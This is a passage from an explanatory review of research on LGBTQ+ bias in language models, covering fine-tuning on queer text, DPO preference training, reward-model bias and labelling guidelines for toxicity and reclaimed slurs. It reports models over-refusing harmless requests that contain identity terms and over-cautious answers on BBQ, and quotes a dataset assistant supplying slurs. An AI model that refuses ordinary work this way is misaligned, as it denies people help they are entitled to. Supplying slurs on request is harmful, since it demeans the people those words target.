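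In both Dutch and German, the highest average scores are for transgender and non-binary people, the only groups whose counterparts are always "cis" or "cisgender". These words are rare outside writing about gender, so the models may handle sentences containing them poorly, and the high scores could partly reflect the counterpart word rather than prejudice. Beuk and Spanakis warn that the test cannot remove such effects entirely. Morch and Braun also note that people mostly use "straight" and "cisgender" in queer-friendly discussions. Fine-tuning on queer-friendly text would therefore change how a model handles both sentences in a pair.

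The choice of stereotypes seems to matter less in Dutch. When Beuk and Spanakis used only the 22 new phrases, the pattern across identities was similar. They also asked respondents how offensive each phrase was. Offensiveness explained less than 1.5% of the variation in every model's preferences, so the score doesn't distinguish mild clichés from vicious insults.

### Missing controls and free text

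None of the four fine-tuning studies trained a matched control, so fine-tuning alone may explain some of the improvement, as it did in the tests by Görge and colleagues. Matched controls for Felkner and colleagues' models would have been trained on 4.1 million sentences of general news or the same number from general tweets. Their two collections were similar in size, so the amount of text can't explain why tweets worked better than news.

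The studies also did not report whether fine-tuning damaged the models' general language ability, which can lower bias scores by itself.

Most of the fine-tuned models are small and old. Felkner and colleagues used models released between 2018 and 2022, and all eight German models had also appeared by 2022. The models in *PRIDE* are more recent but much smaller than leading chatbots, and none of these experiments added the training on preference data that chatbots usually receive. That training could preserve or undo the effect of queer text.

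None of the studies had the fine-tuned models write freely about queer people. Menke and Hagendorff examined individual sentences, but these came from the test, not the models. Felkner and colleagues caution that a low score doesn't prove the stereotypes are gone. A simple next test would be to ask the models for stories, biographies and advice before and after fine-tuning, then have LGBTQ+ readers compare the texts without knowing which model wrote which. Readers could also notice if the training had made every gay character an activist, which is plausible after training on tweets about legislation.

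### Consent and privacy

Felkner and colleagues told survey respondents how they would use the answers, let them skip questions and kept full responses confidential. They don't describe getting similar consent from the people whose tweets they used. They followed Twitter's terms of use and removed identifying information, but this offers limited protection. If someone tweets about coming out to a sister, others may still be able to find the account by searching for the text, even after the username is deleted.

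The German study has the same contrast. The survey asked for explicit consent under European data protection law, which specially protects information about sexual orientation. For the Mastodon posts, Morch and Braun mention no consent, although they searched for words such as "trans", "lesbisch" and "schwul" (gay). Asking thousands or millions of people is difficult, but posting publicly for a small queer-friendly server does not mean agreeing to have the posts used to train a language model, and some people can lose their job or their family if they are exposed.

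Leaving out all community posts also has a drawback, since models would then learn about queer people mostly from outsiders. Veloso and colleagues tried to limit the risk instead. They took Reddit posts only from active public forums without adult content, kept single sentences of 4 to 30 words, and discarded any that contained usernames, email addresses or phone numbers. They share another 121 sentences, whose harmfulness was uncertain, only on request. Like the other researchers, they do not mention getting consent from the people who wrote the posts.

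Privacy also makes the research harder to check. Menke and Hagendorff could not recover the Twitter collection because Twitter had closed its academic access in 2023, and they recovered only 54% of the news articles. The main evidence that community text works better than news therefore comes from tweets that other researchers can no longer download from Twitter. In the Dutch survey, Beuk and Spanakis avoided identifying anyone by recording respondents' LGBTQ+ identities but no other personal details, so they can't tell how well the 43 people represent the Dutch LGBTQ+ community by age, ethnicity or region.

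## Preference data: how alignment training changed bias against transgender and non-binary people

Most chatbots also learn from preference data, which records which of two answers labellers preferred. This alignment training is meant to make a model's answers match what people want. In a comparison of older open models, it often made the portrayal of transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse (TGNB) people worse relative to that of men and women, especially when it followed fine-tuning on the preferred answers. Training on preference pairs written to reduce gender bias has worked better, though mostly on tests that closely resemble the training data.

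### How pairs of answers train a model

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a reward model to give the better answer in each pair a higher score. The chatbot then learns to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs.

DPO keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. For each answer, it divides the probability under the current model by the probability under the reference model, and takes the logarithm. This log-ratio is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. The penalty for a pair is

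−log σ(β × (log-ratio of the better answer − log-ratio of the worse answer)),

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β, often 0.1, controls how far the model can move from the reference.

For example, suppose training has made the better answer about 7.4 times as probable as before, and the worse one a twentieth as probable. The log-ratios are 2 and −3, so their difference is 5, and the penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.47. The penalty would fall by the same amount if both answers had become less probable, with log-ratios of −3 and −8, because the difference would still be 5. DPO trains a model to favour the better of two answers, even if neither is good.

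### Why a "better" answer can be harmful

If a user asks for insults about lesbians, and one answer lists three while the other lists ten, a labeller who has to choose between them will probably pick the shorter list. The three insults then enter the data as a preferred answer.

Such cases are common in HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022 and that many researchers have used since. For part of it, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers and then marked the more harmful of two answers. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) checked about 4,200 of the preferred answers and judged 43.7% harmful and another 44.5% unhelpful, for instance because the model wrote nonsense or repeated the question. Only 11.8% were refusals for safety reasons or explanations of what was wrong with the request.

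Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *GenderAlign*, looked only for gender bias and found it in 293 of 3,154 preferred answers on the subject, or 9%. This lower figure is compatible with that of Chehbouni and colleagues, who counted any answer that went along with a harmful request.

The topics of the pairs also matter, because if an identity term appears mostly in requests a model should refuse, the model may learn to refuse harmless requests that contain it. The helpful part of HH-RLHF has many conversations about cooking and holidays, while the harmless part contains many slurs and uses words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" more often. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models on this data and found that refusal of harmless requests varied between groups.

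### Sixteen models at different stages of training

Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, measured how preference training affects the portrayal of TGNB people. They used two sizes each of Llama and Pythia, two families of open models, in four versions:

- the base model, straight after pretraining
- the base model after supervised fine-tuning, which here means training on the preferred answers alone
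- the base model after DPO
- the base model after supervised fine-tuning and then DPO

The researchers combined 100 names, 50 gender identities and 18 ways of disclosing an identity into 90,000 openings, such as "Alex is genderfluid and" or "Alex came out as genderfluid and". Each model continued every opening five times, and a classifier labelled how each text portrayed the person. The table shows the percentage of texts with negative regard for transgender and non-binary identities minus the percentage for "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl".

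| Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the gap was wider in three of the four models than in their base versions. In Llama 13B it grew from 3.9 to 13.1 points, and nearly all of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B, DPO widened the gap by about three more points after fine-tuning.

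DPO alone gave better results. It clearly lowered the gap in both Pythia models that Ovalle and colleagues tested. In Llama 7B the gap fell by only 0.2 points, well within the margin of error, and in Llama 13B it more than doubled.

Some portrayals of TGNB people got worse, although the gap would also widen if theirs stayed the same while portrayals of men and women improved. For an opening about "an out and proud bigender person", the base Llama 13B wrote about a slow transition that mattered to the couple. After DPO, it wrote that the person was "living a lie" and feared losing their job. The classifier's probability of negative regard rose from 5% to over 90%.

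Ovalle and colleagues read a sample of texts that had changed this sharply and found that the most common themes were social rejection, hardship and sex. Because they chose texts that had become worse, the sample doesn't show how often this happens, and random variation between continuations could explain some of the changes. A story about a trans woman whose boss fires her may also be sympathetic and realistic, but it becomes a stereotype when a model gives nearly every trans character such a story.

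The size of the gap depends partly on the openings. Someone who "came out as a woman" is quite likely to be a trans woman, so the comparison group isn't purely cisgender. The TGNB group includes rare terms such as "gender medium", and also "genderqueer dyke", whose last word is often an insult. But every version of a model received the same openings, so these problems affect the size of the gap more than the changes during training.

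The researchers also measured toxicity with Perspective, which can wrongly flag identity terms as abuse. Across the models trained with DPO, it flagged 0.1% of texts about men, 3.2% about women, 7.2% about transgender people and 42.3% about genderfluid people. *I'm fully who I am* (2023), which introduced this kind of opening, had already tested three older models without preference training. It also found the most toxicity for "genderfluid" and the least for "man", so preference training didn't create this ranking.

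### Testing the reward signal

The log-ratio in DPO measures how much more probable training has made a text, so it acts as an implicit reward. Ovalle and colleagues recorded which sentence had the higher log-ratio in each of 15,600 pairs from WinoQueer. Each pair matches an insult about transgender and non-binary (TGNB) people with a counterpart about cisgender people. If a model treats the groups equally, the TGNB sentence should have the higher log-ratio in about 50% of pairs.

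| Model | Insult about TGNB people had the higher log-ratio: DPO alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 57.7% | 50.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 71.6% | 61.0% |
| Llama 7B | 83.5% | 77.7% |
| Llama 13B | 74.4% | 91.5% |

Ovalle and colleagues conclude that the reward signal favours stigma against TGNB people. But an insult can have a higher log-ratio without the model having become more likely to write it. Suppose DPO makes "Transgender people are unfit for professional work" a tenth as probable as before, and the same sentence about cisgender people a twentieth as probable. The log-ratios are −2.3 and −3.0, so the test counts this as favouring the insult about transgender people, even though both insults have become less likely.

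As in other WinoQueer tests, the rarity of the word "cisgender" could also affect the result. Running the test on compliments would help check this, because they would show the same pattern as insults if DPO made all sentences containing that word less probable. The TGNB group also includes sentences about "LGBTQ" and "queer" people, so the result isn't only about gender identity.

On both tests, Llama 13B did worse after supervised fine-tuning and DPO than after DPO alone. For the other three models, adding supervised fine-tuning widened the gap in negative regard but lowered the share of insults with the higher log-ratio. Pythia 2.8B had the widest gap of any base model, yet came closest to 50% on the reward test.

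The researchers also checked whether the trained models kept the preferences of their reference models. For Llama, the correlations were positive but small, between 0.08 and 0.21. The largest explains only about 4% of the variation in which sentence the reward favoured. For Pythia, the correlations were negative or close to zero. These results are weak evidence that the bias came from the reference models.

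### Training on the preferred answers alone

Ovalle and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning does harm because it trains the model only on the preferred answers. If both answers to a question insult trans people and the labeller prefers the milder one, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write the milder insult, whereas DPO also uses the worse answer for comparison. When DPO follows supervised fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model becomes the reference, and DPO discourages moving far from it.

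The models learned from three preference datasets, which contain little about TGNB people. A keyword search found 1,043 examples in SHP (Reddit discussions), 250 in HH-RLHF and 12 in OASST (conversations by volunteers). The HH-RLHF count is about one conversation in 600, based on the dataset size Chehbouni and colleagues give. The search missed texts that say only "trans", so the true numbers are somewhat higher.

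Some of the examples are hostile or unhelpful. The Reddit discussions include arguments about banning transgender athletes. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user asks for insults about transgender people and the assistant eventually supplies a list of slurs. In another, the user calls trans people nasty and the assistant replies that cis people are nasty.

The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The researchers could have repeated the fine-tuning after removing or correcting the examples about TGNB people. If the gap still widened, something else would have to be the cause, perhaps the many Reddit posts about personal troubles, which could teach a model to continue any life story with a problem. They also had only one training run for each version of a model, so their margins of error cover chance differences between texts but not between training runs.

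### Pairs written to reduce gender bias

Developers can also create preference pairs specifically about gender. Zhang and colleagues built GenderAlign, a set of about 8,000 pairs, from sexist sentences and passages in books about gender inequality. GPT-3.5 turned each text into a question and an unbiased preferred answer. A version of Llama 2 without alignment training wrote the rejected answer. One category covers bias against marginalised genders, and its example is about sexuality. The question includes the claim that gay people tend to molest children, and the rejected answer supports it.

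Human checkers found that 99.7% of the preferred answers were free of gender bias, but that only 50.4% of the rejected answers were biased. So in about half the pairs, the model learned to prefer GPT-3.5's better writing rather than to avoid bias.

Zhang and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama 2 with DPO on GenderAlign and compared them with versions without this training and versions trained on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Three people ranked the answers to 836 new questions, giving 3 points to the least biased answer and 1 to the most biased. The table also shows results on BBQ, the question-answering test in which "unknown" is often the right answer.

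| Model | Preference data | Ranking by people | BBQ accuracy | BBQ bias, ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 1.58 | 27.9% | 2.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | HH-RLHF | 1.91 | 33.1% | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | GenderAlign | 2.51 | 30.7% | 0.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 1.64 | 39.0% | 2.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | HH-RLHF | 2.01 | 40.4% | 3.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | GenderAlign | 2.35 | 39.2% | 1.7 |

People ranked the GenderAlign models as least biased at both sizes. When the researchers cut both datasets to 1,000 pairs with the same mix of bias types, GenderAlign still did better, so the mix doesn't fully explain its advantage. But the test questions came from the same process as GenderAlign's training questions, which favours the models trained on it.

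The BBQ scores are less convincing. Each question has three answer options, so random guessing would be right a third of the time, and none of the 7B models beat that. Random guessing also gives a bias score near zero, so the smaller GenderAlign model's score of 0.3 may have little to do with fairness.

Models trained on GenderAlign had slightly lower BBQ accuracy than those trained on HH-RLHF, by 2.4 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger, but higher accuracy than those with no preference training. The main tests did not measure general helpfulness or refusals, so the models might handle sexist questions well but still lecture users who ask an ordinary question about pregnancy.

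*Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses DPO for a narrower task, training a model to rewrite biased sentences while keeping their meaning.

### Pairs about men and women, tested on other groups

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, tested whether training on preference pairs about men and women would also reduce bias against transgender and gay people. If it did, developers would need less data about each group. They used three newer models that already had some alignment training. They turned 3,847 BBQ questions about men and women into 7,694 pairs, each with the correct answer marked as preferred, and excluded all questions about transgender people and sexual orientation from the training data.

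The table shows accuracy before and after DPO on clear questions and on ambiguous ones, which don't include enough information to answer. For Qwen, the published pre-DPO figures on ambiguous questions conflict with the published totals, so the table gives values calculated from the totals.

| Model | Transgender, ambiguous | Transgender, clear | Orientation, ambiguous | Orientation, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
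| Mistral 7B | 89.0% → 93.5% | 56.2% → 79.6% | 92.4% → 92.3% | 47.8% → 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.4% → 70.4% | 78.0% → 97.0% | 73.4% → 67.8% | 86.1% → 98.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.3% → 97.0% | 70.4% → 73.6% | 94.4% → 94.2% | 85.0% → 92.4% |

Most of the improvement was on clear questions, where the text contained the answer. Paraschou and colleagues suggest that the models had been too cautious, declining to name anyone even on these questions. On this test, then, the training reduced the models' over-caution.

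Llama's accuracy on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation was the exception, falling by 5.6 points, or about 25 of 432 questions. Accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell in all three models. A wrong answer to an ambiguous question means the model named someone without evidence, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether it followed the stereotype.

Training and testing on the same benchmark makes the gains hard to interpret. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned how BBQ questions work rather than anything about fairness. A control model trained on multiple-choice questions unrelated to social groups would help to distinguish between these explanations.

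### Bias in reward models

When a developer trains a chatbot with a reward model, that model's biases can affect every answer the chatbot learns from. Ovalle and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 15 leading model families and found that only the Claude documentation described a bias test on preference data kept out of training.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models that can score answers, 16 of them dedicated reward models. On StereoSet, 12 of the 16 dedicated reward models significantly preferred gender stereotypes, and none preferred the reverse. Models that ranked higher on a standard reward-model benchmark tended to be better at avoiding racial and religious stereotypes, but not gender stereotypes.

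A second test used sentences that differed only in their pronouns, and its results often differed from those of the first. The reward model ArmoRM scored the female and male versions higher about equally often, yet it scored the stereotype higher in about two thirds of StereoSet's gender pairs. Another reward model, Skywork, scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, but in only 61% when the prompt asked for a completion (both figures calculated from the published log-odds). A developer who ran only one of these tests could easily choose a biased reward model.

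Avoiding stereotypes can also make a reward model worse at judging relevance. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes more than the other leading models, scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotyped one in 56% of pairs. The rate fell to about 13% with the explicit prompt, so the problem may be easy to avoid.

Neither test covers sexual orientation or transgender people, though the second includes the pronoun "they". One model, Eurus, preferred "they" to "he" or "she" in more than 80% of pairs. A chatbot trained with it might learn to avoid "he" and "she" even for people who use those pronouns.

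The best evidence on sexuality comes from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), which used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some identity terms, including "homosexuals", scored very low, as did words for violent criminals.

Almost no group of people is a sensible answer to that question, and "homosexuals" is a dated word that often appears in hostile text. But in a separate search on one model, "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring answers for both the greatest and the worst thing ever, which suggests that the model penalised the word itself. Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful answers teaches reward models to avoid such terms, which could lead to the erasure of the groups they name.

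The reward models also gave low scores to sexual subjects. In a list of more than 7,000 things, people, and concepts, visitors to a ranking website placed "human sexual activity" 45th, while the reward models placed it 5,913th on average. Those visitors don't represent the public, but a reward model that scores sexual subjects this low could make a chatbot less likely to give advice on contraception or gay men's health.

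*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether biased labels lead to biased models. The task was to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers changed a growing share of the labels to favour the stereotyped job and trained reward models on them. They then fine-tuned chatbots on the answers the reward models scored highest.

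The more bias the labels contained, the more often GPT-OSS 20B recommended jobs that matched the person's apparent gender. It also began to recommend more stereotyped films, although the training had covered only jobs. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 behaved similarly. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) examines the same process in video generation, following bias from human preferences through image reward models to the finished videos.

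Gaebler and colleagues also tested a reward model that scores answers on 89 criteria and adds up the weighted scores. One criterion measures whether an answer treats people differently because of their gender, but not which gender benefits. The reward model therefore cannot easily learn to prefer stereotypes, and the biased labels had little effect on the chatbot's recommendations. The method depends on having the right criteria, and the experiment covered only men and women.

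### Older open models and current chatbots

The figures from Ovalle and colleagues don't apply directly to current chatbots. The Llama and Pythia models they tested date from 2023 and have at most 13 billion parameters. The researchers also had the models continue a sentence, whereas people usually ask a chatbot a question.

The preference datasets that researchers commonly use have also changed. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) analyses five current ones, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, and none of them is among the three in Ovalle's study. A keyword search would be an easy way to check whether these newer datasets contain more about TGNB people.

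DPO is still in use. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), the report on a Hebrew language model, describes using it to train on 260,000 preference pairs, more than half of them from a large public collection. The experiments by Gaebler and colleagues show that newer models still learn gender bias from biased labels, so the risk remains even if the size of the effect has changed.

Preference training might correct a model's stated views more than its associations, which would explain the gap Hirsch and colleagues found between the two in newer chatbots. Testing this would require the same model before and after preference training, along with the preference pairs it learned from, but the companies behind the leading chatbots keep this data private.

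## Changing the instructions for people who label text and model answers

Labellers decide which comments a toxicity classifier learns to flag and which answers a chatbot learns to prefer, usually by following written instructions. Researchers have rewritten these instructions, told labellers more about who wrote a text, and recruited labellers from the groups the text is about. Each change affected the labels, and detailed instructions made labellers agree far more often. Very few of these studies trained a generative model, so there is much less evidence about how these changes affect what chatbots write.

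### How "gay" became a sign of abuse

A classifier can become biased even if every label it learns from is correct. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Labellers marked a comment as toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave the discussion. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

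In the researchers' test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had the same share, about 12,300 of its comments were toxic, and about 370 of those contained "gay". About 640 training comments contained the word in total, so about 58% of those were toxic. A classifier trained on data where "gay" appears mostly in insults learns to treat the word itself as evidence of abuse, and this one gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score.

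The last column of the table gives this share for other terms, estimated in the same way. The estimates for the rarest terms depend on a few dozen comments each.

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Comments with the term that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
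| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

Dixon and colleagues corrected the imbalance by adding 4,620harmless passages that contained the most affected terms. They took the passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed that they were harmless. In a check of 1,000, 99.5% were. They also balanced the data separately for short and long texts. Toxic comments tend to be short, so a classifier could otherwise have learned that only long texts about gay people are harmless. As a control, they trained another classifier with 4,620 random passages added.

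They tested the classifiers on 77,000 sentences made from templates, such as "I am a gay person, ask me anything", half of them toxic. For each identity term t, they calculated the false-positive rate FPR_t, which is the share of harmless sentences with that term that the classifier flagged. They then added up the differences from the overall rate:

Σ |FPR − FPR_t|.

The total was 74.13 for the original classifier, 77.72 for the control and 52.94 for the corrected one. The correction removed a little under a third of the differences between terms, while extra text alone, as in the control, did not reduce them. The corrected classifier recognised toxic comments in general almost as well as the original.

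A total of 74 is too large for one classifier, because the researchers used 51 terms and each term's rate can differ from the overall rate by at most 1. The total is probably a sum across the ten training runs of each version. If so, the average term's rate was about 15 percentage points away from the overall rate before the correction and 10 points away after it.

Dixon and colleagues did not test a generative model, but similar labels affect which text such models are trained on. According to Veloso and colleagues, Dolma's toxicity classifier was trained on labelled comments that Jigsaw collected.

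### What labellers know about the writer

Labellers usually see a text without knowing who wrote it. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) tested whether giving labellers more information would change their judgements. The experiment was about race, but its design could apply to other groups.

Crowdworkers judged 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five judgements per tweet in each condition. One set of workers saw only the tweet. Another also saw the dialect that a program had estimated from the tweet's words, and a third was told to consider the writer's likely race. The table shows how they answered when asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone.

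| Information given to labellers | No | Maybe | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 32.3% | 25.1% | 42.5% |
| Dialect | 44.1% | 22.7% | 33.1% |
| Likely race | 41.4% | 28.4% | 30.1% |

Either kind of information cut the share of "yes" answers by around a quarter. However, Sap and colleagues had no independent standard for which tweets were offensive, so they could not show that the new labels were more accurate. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered "yes" less often to avoid seeming prejudiced.

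Applying the method to sexuality would be risky. A program that guessed from people's posts whether they were gay would often be wrong, and it could expose them when it was right.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, had labellers judge each text twice so that they did not have to guess the writer's identity. The researchers took 109 tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and inserted different LGBTQ+ slurs into each. Six transgender and non-binary labellers shared the work of judging whether each version would be harmful if its writer belonged to the group the slur refers to, and whether it would be harmful if the writer did not. They marked 15.5% of the texts as harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second.

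The labellers' instructions explain part of this gap. They defined harm using eleven criteria, nine of which, including using a slur as an insult and spreading negative stereotypes, applied only if the writer was an outsider. A labeller who followed the definition strictly would have labelled most insults from insiders as not harmful. Giving another group of labellers a definition that doesn't mention the writer would show how much of the gap reflects labellers' own views.

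The labellers still marked some insiders' texts as harmful, and were more likely to do so when the writer applied the slur to other people.

### Labellers from the groups concerned

Developers could also hire labellers from the groups the text is about. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared three groups of American labellers: LGBTQ people, African Americans, and a control group who were neither. Five people from each group judged each of 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned LGBTQ people, a third African Americans, and a third neither.

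On average, the LGBTQ labellers were slightly stricter. The odds that the control group would call a comment toxic were 0.957 times those for the LGBTQ group, so if LGBTQ labellers marked 10% of comments as toxic, the control group would mark 9.6%. The gap was a little wider for attacks on someone's identity, where the control group would mark 9.1% if LGBTQ labellers marked 10%.

These small averages hide larger disagreements in both directions. For 12.5% of the comments, the two groups' average scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. One comment described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour. All five LGBTQ labellers called it toxic, while nobody in the control group did. When another commenter expressed fear for the gay members of their family, four of the five control labellers called the comment toxic and no LGBTQ labeller did.

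Goyal and colleagues then trained a classifier on each group's labels. The table shows the probability that each classifier ranked a random toxic text above a random harmless one.

| Test | Control labels | LGBTQ labels | African American labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences made from templates | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| HateCheck, a test of hate speech | 74.6% | 79.2% | 70.9% |
| News comments | 90.3% | 86.9% | 91.4% |

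The classifier trained on the LGBTQ group's labels scored best on two tests and worst on the third, which used news comments. The low score may not be a fault, because ordinary crowdworkers supplied the answers counted as correct for that test. If LGBTQ labellers judge some comments differently, a classifier trained on their labels will lose points on those comments for agreeing with them.

The classifier trained on labels from African American annotators handled harmless text containing "gay" or "queer" less well than the control classifier did. Training on labels from LGBTQ annotators improved the results for both words.

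Members of the same group also disagree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), 21 people labelled posts containing a slur that targets their own community, with 100 posts each for the f-word (against gay men), the b-word (against women) and the n-word (against Black people). When labellers assumed that a member of the community had written the post, their agreement on whether to report it was only 0.17 for the f-word and the n-word and 0.20 for the b-word, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

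Some disagreements came from missing context. In a few posts the f-slur meant a cigarette, as it does in Britain, and in others the b-word referred to a dog. Other disagreements came from the labellers' own histories with the words. The researchers recruited through networks for people who work in AI, so their labellers don't represent the wider communities. But since even this fairly similar group disagreed so much, a developer can't learn how gay people in general see a slur by hiring one or two gay labellers.

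### One rule or many opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that developers should choose between two kinds of instructions before collecting any labels. Prescriptive instructions set out one detailed rule, which labellers apply whatever their own views. A company needs these if it wants its classifier to enforce a policy. Descriptive instructions ask for labellers' own opinions, and the developer keeps the disagreements as information. A researcher needs these to find out how people view a slur.

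Their experiment tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful. The second received detailed guidelines, and the third received only a short definition of hate speech.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (κ) |
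|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The last column uses Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. In the first group, labellers would have agreed on about 67% of the posts by chance because they gave one answer much more often than the other. Their score was therefore (0.739 − 0.674)/(1 − 0.674) = 0.20.

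The short definition did no better than asking for opinions. A developer who gives labellers one sentence about hate speech may believe that the labellers are applying a rule when they are mostly applying their own views. The difference between following a rule and giving an opinion may help explain why Dorn's labellers, who had a long definition, agreed much more than Chance's, who mainly said what they would want a moderation system to do. However, the two studies used different texts and measures.

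Labellers can agree with each other and still be following a bad rule. Twenty people could consistently mark every sentence with "dyke" as hateful because the guidelines told them to. Röttger and colleagues favour prescriptive guidelines partly because outsiders can read a published rule and object to it. They also warn that a single rule can exclude minority views if the people concerned have no say in writing it.

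*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that labellers also record which guideline they applied to each text. If a classifier later flags harmless posts by lesbians, the developer can find the guideline responsible and relabel the texts it affected.

### Two instructions for the same sentence

An invented example shows how the wording could affect a reclaimed slur. Suppose the text is "Dyke march on Saturday! Can't wait to see all my favourite dykes." A vague instruction might read:

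> Mark the text as hateful if it contains offensive language about a group of people.

Two labellers read the same text, in which someone uses a slur while looking forward to meeting friends. One marks it as hateful because of the slur, and the other marks it as harmless because the message is friendly. Both have followed the instruction, because it doesn't explain whether a word can be offensive by itself.

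A revised instruction could read:

> (1) Mark the text as hateful if it attacks, threatens or demeans people because of their gender or sexuality. A slur alone is not enough. (2) Mark it as not hateful if the writer uses a slur with affection or pride, quotes it, or discusses the word. (3) If the text could be either, mark it as unclear and note what information is missing. Do not guess the writer's identity. (4) Record the number of the rule you used.

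In this version, the sentence is not hateful under rule 2, because the writer calls the people "my favourite" and plans to join them. The labeller doesn't need to know whether the writer is a lesbian. "The dykes are back in the park" would be unclear under rule 3, since it could be a joke among friends or a neighbour's complaint.

Nobody has tested this draft, and some people would reject it. A lesbian who has had the word shouted at her may not want anyone's use of it treated as harmless, and a hostile writer could fake affection to get past rule 2. A developer would also have to decide what to do with the unclear texts. Keeping them in pretraining data does little harm, but using them as examples of good chatbot answers would be careless.

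Labellers who judge a chatbot's answers need different instructions from those who label text, because a chatbot does not belong to any of these communities. It should be able to explain what a dyke march is without calling the user a dyke. If the same instruction covered both jobs, a developer might have to choose between removing queer people's writing from the data and letting the chatbot use slurs freely.

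Changing the question can also change the result, as when Stranisci and colleagues asked labellers whether they would remove a sentence rather than whether it was toxic.

### AI models that label from a written policy

Developers increasingly give written labelling policies to AI models instead of people. Dorn and colleagues gave three language models the same definition of harm as their human labellers. One version of the prompt left out who had written the text. Another included whether the writer belonged to the group, along with four worked examples with explanations.

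The table shows the results for texts that the models should have judged as written by insiders. The last column is a rough calculation from the published figures.

| Model | Prompt | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Definition only | 97% | about 81% |
| GPT-3.5 | With writer and examples | 90% | about 37% |
| Llama 2 13B | Definition only | 90% | about 70% |
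| Llama 2 13B | With writer and examples | 78% | about 21% |
| Mistral 7B | Definition only | 65% | about 38% |
| Mistral 7B | With writer and examples | 28% | about 11% |

With the fuller prompt, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 flagged far fewer harmless texts and missed only a few more harmful ones. Mistral mostly flagged fewer texts of both kinds.

Dorn and colleagues also report that the models did worst on texts whose wording showed that an insider had written them, such as a post that uses "us" for the group. This finding seems to result from their choice of measure. The published figures suggest that only about 15 of these 464 texts were harmful, so even a few mistaken flags would outnumber the correct ones. Given only the definition, GPT-3.5 flagged about 59% of the harmless texts in this set, compared with about 81% in the full set. It was still far too strict, but it seems to have made some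 use of the clues in the wording.

These models are old, but newer systems have similar problems. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight systems, including GPT-4o and several models built for moderation, on the 300 posts from *IYKYK*. They did this partly because Perspective, the classifier behind many of the filtering experiments, is being shut down and platforms are turning to language models. Each system had to decide whether a slur was reclaimed or derogatory. Where possible, they tested it with a basic prompt and again with definitions of the two uses added.

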